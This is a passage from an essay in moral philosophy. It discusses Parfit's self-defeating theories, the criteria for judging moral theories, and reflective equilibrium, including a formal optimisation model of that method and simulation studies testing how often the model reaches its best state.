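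The third worry is that a self-defeating theory excuses people too easily. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to comment on a student's job talk and has plenty of time, but he knows that if he agrees, he will watch old James Bond films instead. If he declines, a colleague will give the student mediocre comments on time. Fullhart thinks that Procrastinate should decline, given what he will do, but that the student can still blame him for not doing a job he could easily have done. Andy deserves no such blame, because he could not choose for Betty, and betraying her was the best he could do for himself whatever she chose.

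Fullhart's answer about consistency is convincing. His answer about guidance works well where people choose separately and can't influence one another. If they expect to meet again, they often do better for themselves by cooperating at first and refusing to cooperate with anyone who betrays them, so the two perspectives largely agree. His treatment of the professor implies that someone can do what he ought to do, all things considered, and still be to blame for passing up an alternative. That is easier to accept than Clare's blameless wrongdoing, because the professor is to blame for the laziness that made it best for him to decline.

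### Whether morality is a collective code

Parfit would accept much of this about self-interest. Advice about self-interest, like investment advice, can be sound even if it might not work once everybody takes it. But he thinks morality is "essentially a collective code", an answer to the question of how we should all act, and that a moral theory therefore fails if it is directly self-defeating for a group.

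Parfit brings this charge against common-sense morality, under which parents should give some priority to their own children. Suppose that each of two parents can either give her own child one unit of benefit or enable the other parent to give hers two. Whatever the other does, each parent can get her own child one more unit by favouring him. If both do this, each child gets one unit, though each could have had two. In a larger version, poor fishermen who each catch as much as they can for their families exhaust the stock, and all their children end up with less to eat. Parfit concludes that we should revise common-sense morality so that people make the impartial choice when enough others will do so for all their children to gain.

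Adams replies that common-sense morality already requires the fishermen to agree on limits and forbids any of them to take advantage of the others' restraint, as Parfit later conceded. Adams also argues that in most conflicts between family and strangers, some people would gain from impartiality and others would lose. Common-sense morality isn't self-defeating in Parfit's sense in those cases, so his argument doesn't apply to them.

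Adams also questions whether every moral theory aims at outcomes. A doctor may think she must do her best for the patient in front of her, even if neglecting that patient a little would earn her the money for equipment that would help many more patients later. She knows that acting on this principle may mean she treats fewer patients well over her career, but she still achieves her aim, which is to treat this patient well.

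Finally, Adams calls it "implausibly romantic" to test a theory by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly, since nobody expects that to happen. If a collective code is one that parents and schools teach, we should compare the effects of teaching different codes to people who will follow them imperfectly. The choice of test can make a large practical difference. Parfit points out that, given what other people will actually give to the poor, a rich person should give away almost everything. The amount that would be best if every rich person gave it might be only half her income, or a quarter. He finds this second approach appealing but warns that some versions would have people ignore what others will actually do, with disastrous results.

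Fullhart's argument concerns theories of what people should do all things considered, and he does not try to refute Parfit's claim about morality. If morality has to work collectively, Andy's moral reasons favour silence, but his self-interest still favours betrayal and he has to decide between them. Fullhart does point out that Parfit has to explain why a moral code may allow failures at the collective level but must not guarantee them. If any such failure disqualified a moral theory, Slice and Patch would disqualify consequentialism too.

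### What success is for a moral theory

Consequentialism does well on some tests of a moral theory and badly on others. One test is whether the theory fits our considered judgements about particular cases. Most people think that a trolley driver with failed brakes may steer away from five people towards one, but that a surgeon must not kill a healthy person to give his organs to five patients. A consequentialist who counts only lives would agree with the first judgement and reject the second. Hooker (2021) argues in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics* that rule consequentialism does much better on this test. If society accepted a rule that let surgeons kill for organs, people would presumably be afraid to enter a hospital.

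Consequentialists can make their theory fit our moral judgements better by counting more things as bad. In his last book, Parfit explored a version in which breaking a promise is bad in itself. If breaking a promise would benefit people by one unit more than keeping it, but the breach itself counts as two units of harm, keeping the promise is right. But a theorist who is free to choose such numbers can match almost any judgement, and a good fit is then little evidence that the theory is true. The added values need some support besides the judgement they were added to match. Hooker makes a related point that if philosophers select the version of each rival theory that best fits our judgements, it is no surprise when the selected versions largely agree, and fit is then little help in choosing between them. Parfit ended by arguing that rule consequentialism was more plausible than act consequentialism.

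Act consequentialism looks better when we judge theories by how simple they are and how much they explain. A single principle can account for why people should usually keep promises, why they may sometimes break them, and why a lie that ruins someone is worse than a lie about a haircut. Common-sense morality is closer to a list of duties and permissions, and leaves open whether a deeper principle unites them. But each value that consequentialists add to match our judgements makes their theory less simple.

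The philosopher Holly Smith has examined the demand that people be able to use a moral principle to make decisions. If the right act is the one that will actually have the best results, nobody can know which act is right. Consequentialists can switch to expected results, but even the rescuer choosing between east and west needs probabilities that she may not have. They can also recommend simple rules for daily life and check later which ones worked. Such rules may give good guidance, but people are then guided by the rules rather than by the principle that justifies them.

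The last test of a moral theory is whether it does good when people believe it. If Parfit's guess about pure do-gooders is right, consequentialism may fail this test by its own standard of good results. But a critic who rejects it for this reason is judging a theory by its consequences, which is odd if she thinks that is the wrong way to judge acts. Parfit also gives an example against treating a belief's good effects as evidence that it is true. A man on a desert island is the slave of someone who threatens to blow up the island and always carries out his threats. The slave could almost certainly free himself by visibly coming to believe that it is rational to ignore every threat, because threatening him would then be pointless. He acquires the belief, but one day his former master forgets this and threatens him over a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, and both men die. It was sensible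 to acquire the belief, but the belief was still false, because it is not rational to ignore a threat when giving up a coconut would save your life.

Some philosophers think that moral theories answer different questions, so it is a mistake to look for one that passes every test. Virtue ethics is about what sort of person to be, which matters most in private life. Theories based on agreement suit people who share a house or run a political party and need rules they can all accept. Consequentialism suits an official with a fixed goal, such as a health minister who has money for vaccines and wants to prevent as many deaths as possible. Jason Brennan calls a view of this kind "theory multiplism". On this view, we should ask whether a theory gives good answers to its own question. The surgeon's case would then count against using consequentialism when treating patients, but not against using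 it to set a vaccine budget.

This seems a sensible way to use the theories, and it explains why each can look obviously right in the examples usually given for it. It is harder to apply when two questions arise at once. If the health minister's own daughter needs an expensive drug that would use up the money for a thousand vaccinations, he has to answer both as a father and as a minister. He needs a further standard to decide which theory should prevail, and philosophers would have to say how to test that standard too.

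## Reflective equilibrium and methods with no outside check

Philosophers usually test moral principles by *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. The CAST investigators could count deaths to find out whether a drug worked, but nobody has a similar way to find out whether a moral principle is true.

Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s to explain how people justify rules of logic. They give up a rule if it allows an inference they cannot accept, and an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice*. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, and many philosophers use it without mentioning it.

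### Fitting principles to judgements

Suppose a woman is sure that a doctor must not tell gravely ill patients that they are healthy. She is equally sure that a dinner guest may praise overcooked fish. She first tries the principle that lying is always wrong, but then the guest's praise would be wrong. She next allows lies that spare someone's feelings, but then the doctor could lie too. Her third principle is that a lie is wrong if the other person needs the truth to make an important decision, and it fits both judgements. It also implies that she was wrong last week to call a friend's hopeless business plan promising, which she had thought was merely polite. She could amend the principle again, but she finds it convincing, so she accepts that she was wrong to praise the plan.

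Rawls wanted people to start from *considered judgements*, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, people look for principles that match their existing judgements and correct those judgements only slightly. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this.

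The philosopher Norman Daniels added that these background theories need some support of their own. If the woman defends her principle about lying with a theory of respect, but accepts that theory only because it condemns the doctor's lie, she is counting the same judgement twice.

### The method as an optimisation

"Agreement" between principles and judgements is a vague aim. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced it with a score that a computer can maximise. Their model is of the narrow version. An imaginary agent considers N claims, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open. The logical connections between the claims are fixed in advance. Her *commitments* are the views she holds on these claims, and her *theory* is a consistent set of principles chosen from the same claims or their denials. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1,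 make up the score:

- *Account* (A) is how well the theory matches her commitments. It equals 1 − (D/N)². D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no view.
- *Systematicity* (S) is how much the theory implies with how few principles. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1)/number of implications)², where the principles count among the implications.
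- *Faithfulness* (F) is how much of her starting view she has kept. It equals 1 − (D₀/N)², where D₀ is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The *achievement function* is the weighted sum of the three:

Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F

The weights α add up to 1. The agent starts by choosing the theory that gives the highest Z given her current commitments. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything, a state called a *fixed point*. No step can lower Z and the number of possible states is finite, so she always reaches a fixed point.

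In one example there are seven claims. Two of them, P and Q, are general. P implies the judgements a, b and c but rules out d. Q implies c, d and e but rules out b. The agent starts by accepting all five judgements and has no view on P or Q. Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. The formulas then give these scores:

| Step | Theory | Commitments | Z |
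|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | Q, a | a, b, c, d, e | 0.970 |
| 2. Revise commitments | Q, a | not P, Q, a, not b, c, d, e | 0.987 |
| 3. Revise the theory | Q | not P, Q, a, not b, c, d, e | 0.991 |
| 4. Revise commitments | Q | not P, Q, not b, c, d, e | 0.992 |

At first the agent needs both Q and a as principles, because Q does not imply a. (P and e would have scored just as well, and the computer breaks ties at random.) She then accepts everything her theory implies, which means rejecting b. With her other commitments in order, the simpler theory is worth the small loss in account, so she drops a as a principle. Finally she gives up a altogether, because nothing in her theory supports it, and two more steps change nothing.

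No other state has a higher score, though the mirror-image state built on P has the same score. The theory also implies all her commitments and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues call a state that meets both conditions a *full* reflective equilibrium.

The fourth step was a close decision. With weights of 0.12 for faithfulness and 0.53 for systematicity, the agent would have kept a and stopped with a belief her theory does not explain.

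### How often the agent reaches the best state

Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random starting points with the same seven claims. In 95% of the runs the agent reached the best available score, and 75% of those runs ended in full equilibrium.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model much more widely in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They generated 200 random sets of logical connections among six to nine claims and combined them with different starting commitments, 36 sets of weights and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. In the original version, 76% of the end points had the best available score, but only 9% were full equilibria. The table shows how much these percentages depend on the weights.

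| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | End points with the best score | End points in full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 98% | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 66% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 66% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 31% | 31% |

If account has little weight and systematicity has a great deal, the agent nearly always finds a best state, but hardly any of the best states are full equilibria. If account has a great deal of weight, every best state is a full equilibrium, but the agent usually fails to find one. The weights in the first study lie halfway between those in the second and third rows, and the results in those rows are far below 95% and 75%. The seven claims in the first study seem to have been an unusually easy case.

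The agent changes either her theory or her commitments at each step, so she can miss the best state when reaching it would require changing both at once. Real people have a harder time, since they cannot compare every possible set of beliefs. A reconstruction of Judith Thomson's article on the trolley problem needs 25 claims, and Freivogel and Cacean calculate that the agent would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each revision. When they let the agent change her view on only one claim at a time, 33% of the end points had the best score and 5% were full equilibria.

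The results also depend on how the formula treats distances. Beisbart and colleagues square the distances in their measures, and Freivogel and Cacean point out that nothing in particular motivates this. Without the squaring, a small change in the weights can have a drastic effect. If account outweighs faithfulness even slightly, every best state is a full equilibrium, but if faithfulness outweighs account, the agent keeps all her starting commitments in every best state.

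The procedure made the agent's views more consistent, since about 55% of the random starting sets were free of contradictions, compared with 73% of the end points in the original version. A low rate of full equilibrium is not a disaster, because someone can understand a subject better without having a principle for everything she believes. But a person who has reflected until she sees nothing left to change cannot assume that she has found her most coherent view.

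Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two ways to understand the model. On a consequentialist reading, the goal is to reach the best state, and the steps are a means to it. On a proceduralist reading, a view is justified because the agent followed the right steps, whatever the result. They mostly use the first reading, which gives them a standard independent of the procedure and lets them measure how often the procedure fails. But that standard considers only how well the agent's beliefs fit together and how far she has moved from her starting point.

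### What a high score shows

Without faithfulness, almost anything could score well in the model. Freivogel and Cacean note that if faithfulness has zero weight, the best states are all the theories with one principle, each combined with whatever that principle implies. They all have a perfect score. Faithfulness excludes most of these states, but only by keeping the agent close to what she already believed.

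Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for that tie. The starting commitments may have some credibility of their own, and an agent who abandons too many of them may have changed the subject. Richard Brandt had challenged the first reason in 1979, arguing that nobody had shown that a person's confidence in a moral belief is evidence that the belief is credible. If it is not, making her beliefs coherent may only give her a more coherent set of false beliefs.

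Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrated the problem in 2010 with someone whose considered judgement is that people are morally required to kill at random. She may be calm and well informed, with nothing to gain. She can apply the method without a mistake and still hold that judgement at the end. In the formal model, an agent who starts with that principle and exactly the beliefs that follow from it has a score of 1 before she reflects at all, so she stops at once.

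Most people who had such a belief would also have ordinary ones that conflict with it, and the method can then lead them to reject the odd belief if the ordinary ones support one another. In another of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the agent starts with a, b, c and Q. Since Q rules out b, she has to give something up. P explains a, b and c together, so in the best state she rejects Q.

Seeking coherence is much less likely to correct a mistake that fits well with other mistakes. Someone brought up in a slave-owning society might have a hundred judgements that support slavery and one uneasy feeling that a particular child should not be sold. She could make her views more coherent by explaining away the feeling. The formal model would favour this, because it counts every commitment equally. A real person might be surer about the child than about all the rest and revise her other judgements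 to fit, but coherence alone favours keeping the judgements that support slavery.

The philosopher Max Hayward objects more generally that reflection selects for coherence, and that we have no reason to think the moral truth is coherent. The example with P and Q shows how this selection could go wrong. The agent's five starting judgements do not contradict one another, so they could all be true. If they are, P is false because it rules out d, and Q is false because it rules out b. She nevertheless ends up accepting Q and rejecting b, which leaves her with four true beliefs and two false ones, even though her score has risen from 0.970 to 0.992.

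Hayward's objection has less force against consistency. If there are moral truths, they can't contradict each other, so a person with contradictory judgements must be wrong about at least one of them. Resolving the contradiction may remove the error, and at least means the person is no longer guaranteed to be wrong about one of them. But people who seek reflective equilibrium usually also want a few principles to explain many judgements, and morality might be a long list of separate duties. Physicists have some reason to trust simple theories because many have gone on to predict new observations, but moral philosophers have no comparable record.

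### Defences of the method

T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's best-known defenders, thinks Brandt's objection pays too much attention to the starting judgements and too little to what people do with them. Someone in wide equilibrium has compared her view with its rivals, noticed contradictions and heard the arguments against it. Her view is usually more credible than that of someone who has done none of this. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't show how credible either view is.

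Critics also have evidence that the starting judgements are unreliable. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' judgements depended on the order and wording of the cases, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. Peter Singer argues that people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others because humans evolved an emotional reaction to violence at close range. He thinks it is morally irrelevant whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

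Defenders reply that wide equilibrium can take such findings into account, since psychology is among the theories people are supposed to consider. This reply is useful because a philosopher who gives opposite verdicts depending on which case she hears first can learn that at least one verdict is mistaken by her own standards, even if she doesn't know which answer is correct. Such experiments are a partial outside check, since they can't detect an error that everyone makes whatever order the cases come in.

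Singer and Joseph Raz complain that a method which absorbs every criticism is empty. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but says the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified in advance or leaving a class out. This is a real restriction, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether the result is true.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, oppose filtering out unreasonable judgements from the start. They would drop even Rawls's conditions on considered judgements and let people assess doubtful judgements as part of the process. They have good reason to distrust a filter, since whoever designs one needs some view of which moral beliefs are reasonable. To exclude the random killer's judgements, the designer would already need the answer that the method was supposed to find.

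Another defence is that no scientific method guarantees truth either. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Carl Knight's comparison with a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism, who may appear to follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and nobody blames science for that. Knight is right that we shouldn't demand a guarantee. But other geologists can date the creationist's rocks, with results that don't depend on whether they share his convictions, while the random killer's critics can only oppose her moral judgements with their own.

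In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight gives a better argument for using the method anyway. Nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so anyone justifying a principle must appeal to human judgement at some point. If so, the critics must also rely on their own judgements. This gives people a reason to use reflective equilibrium rather than ignore most of their judgements, but not to be confident in the results.

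### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think that some acts are right or wrong whatever people conclude after reflecting. They see reflective equilibrium as an imperfect procedure, like a criminal trial, so they can easily say that the random killer followed the method and got the wrong answer.

It is harder to tell how often people who reach reflective equilibrium are still wrong. DNA tests have cleared some convicted prisoners, which gives some idea of how often courts are wrong. Ethics has no such test, but disagreement can provide a minimum. Suppose 70% of the people who reach equilibrium think it is permissible to divert a trolley from five people towards one, and 30% think it is forbidden. If there is a single correct answer, at least 30% of them are wrong. If they all agreed, the minimum would be zero, but they might still all be wrong.

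Ronzoni and Valentini raise the more basic difficulty that nobody has proved that a moral reality exists, or that people can detect it. They treat disagreement over the trolley problem as a reason for some scepticism. A realist could answer that people also disagree about facts that nobody doubts exist, but in those cases they can usually explain what would settle the disagreement.

Some defenders of reflective equilibrium say that it only has to justify moral beliefs, not track the truth perfectly. This is a reasonable standard for an imperfect procedure, but a realist should still want justified beliefs to be more likely to be true. For that, people's starting judgements must be somewhat reliable, and their errors must be scattered enough that the true judgements fit together better than the false ones. The slave-owning society's errors are not scattered enough. A realist who trusts the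 method is assuming that her own society does better, and she can't confirm this just from how well her beliefs fit together.

### If the procedure makes the result right

Constructivists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind. They hold that a principle is correct because a suitable procedure would produce it. If reflective equilibrium is that procedure, Brandt's worry about coherent fiction largely disappears, since there is no separate truth to misrepresent. The lack of an outside check is then no more a defect than it is in a fair gamble.

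The random killer is a much worse problem on this view. She carried out the procedure, so her conclusion seems correct, at least for her. Scanlon says we need not accept this just because somebody searched conscientiously. He suggests finding out where her reflection diverged from ours and asking who made the better decision at that point. This is sensible advice, but "better" has to mean something other than following the procedure, because she followed it.

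A constructivist can respond by making the procedure more demanding. For example, nobody in Rawls's original position would agree to random killing, since they could not know whether they would be among the victims. The constructivist must then explain why this procedure is suitable and one that the random killer might design is not. Rawls answers that the original position fits our considered judgements in reflective equilibrium, including the judgement that nobody should be able to tailor principles to their own advantage.

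We therefore have to interpret reflective equilibrium again, this time as a way of judging whether the original position is suitable. If our reflection *makes* the original position suitable, people with different starting judgements could make another procedure suitable, and the random killer might be one of those people. If reflection only *discovers* that the original position is suitable, the constructivist would have to explain how we can know a fact that our reflection did not create, much as the realist has to explain how we know that killing is wrong. Rawls had the more limited aim of finding principles that citizens with different moral and religious views could all accept for political purposes, and for that it may be enough that most of them share the relevant judgements.

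Another difficulty is that no one has ever completed the wide version of the method. A pure procedure makes its result right only when people carry it out, so on a strict reading no moral principle would be right yet. Constructivists can say instead that the right principles are those people *would* reach if they finished. This is more plausible, and it lets them call someone's present view mistaken. But it also sets a standard independent of anyone's actual reflection, which makes that reflection an imperfect procedure.

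Even a completed process might not give one answer. Freivogel and Cacean report that 62% of the set-ups in the original model had more than one best state. The agent who began with a to e could have ended with P or Q, depending on a random choice between equally good theories. If one person reached P and another reached Q, they would disagree about b and d, and the procedure could not settle the disagreement. Scanlon is willing to say that conflicting views can be equally justified. This is easier to accept if b concerns white lies than if it concerns whether a surgeon may kill a patient.

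The weights would matter most to a constructivist. A realist can treat them as a rough guess about how to find the truth, and change them if they seem to work badly. For a constructivist, the procedure itself makes a belief right, so the weights are part of what makes it right and need justification. In the example with seven claims, raising the weight of faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.12 was enough to decide whether the agent should go on believing claim a.
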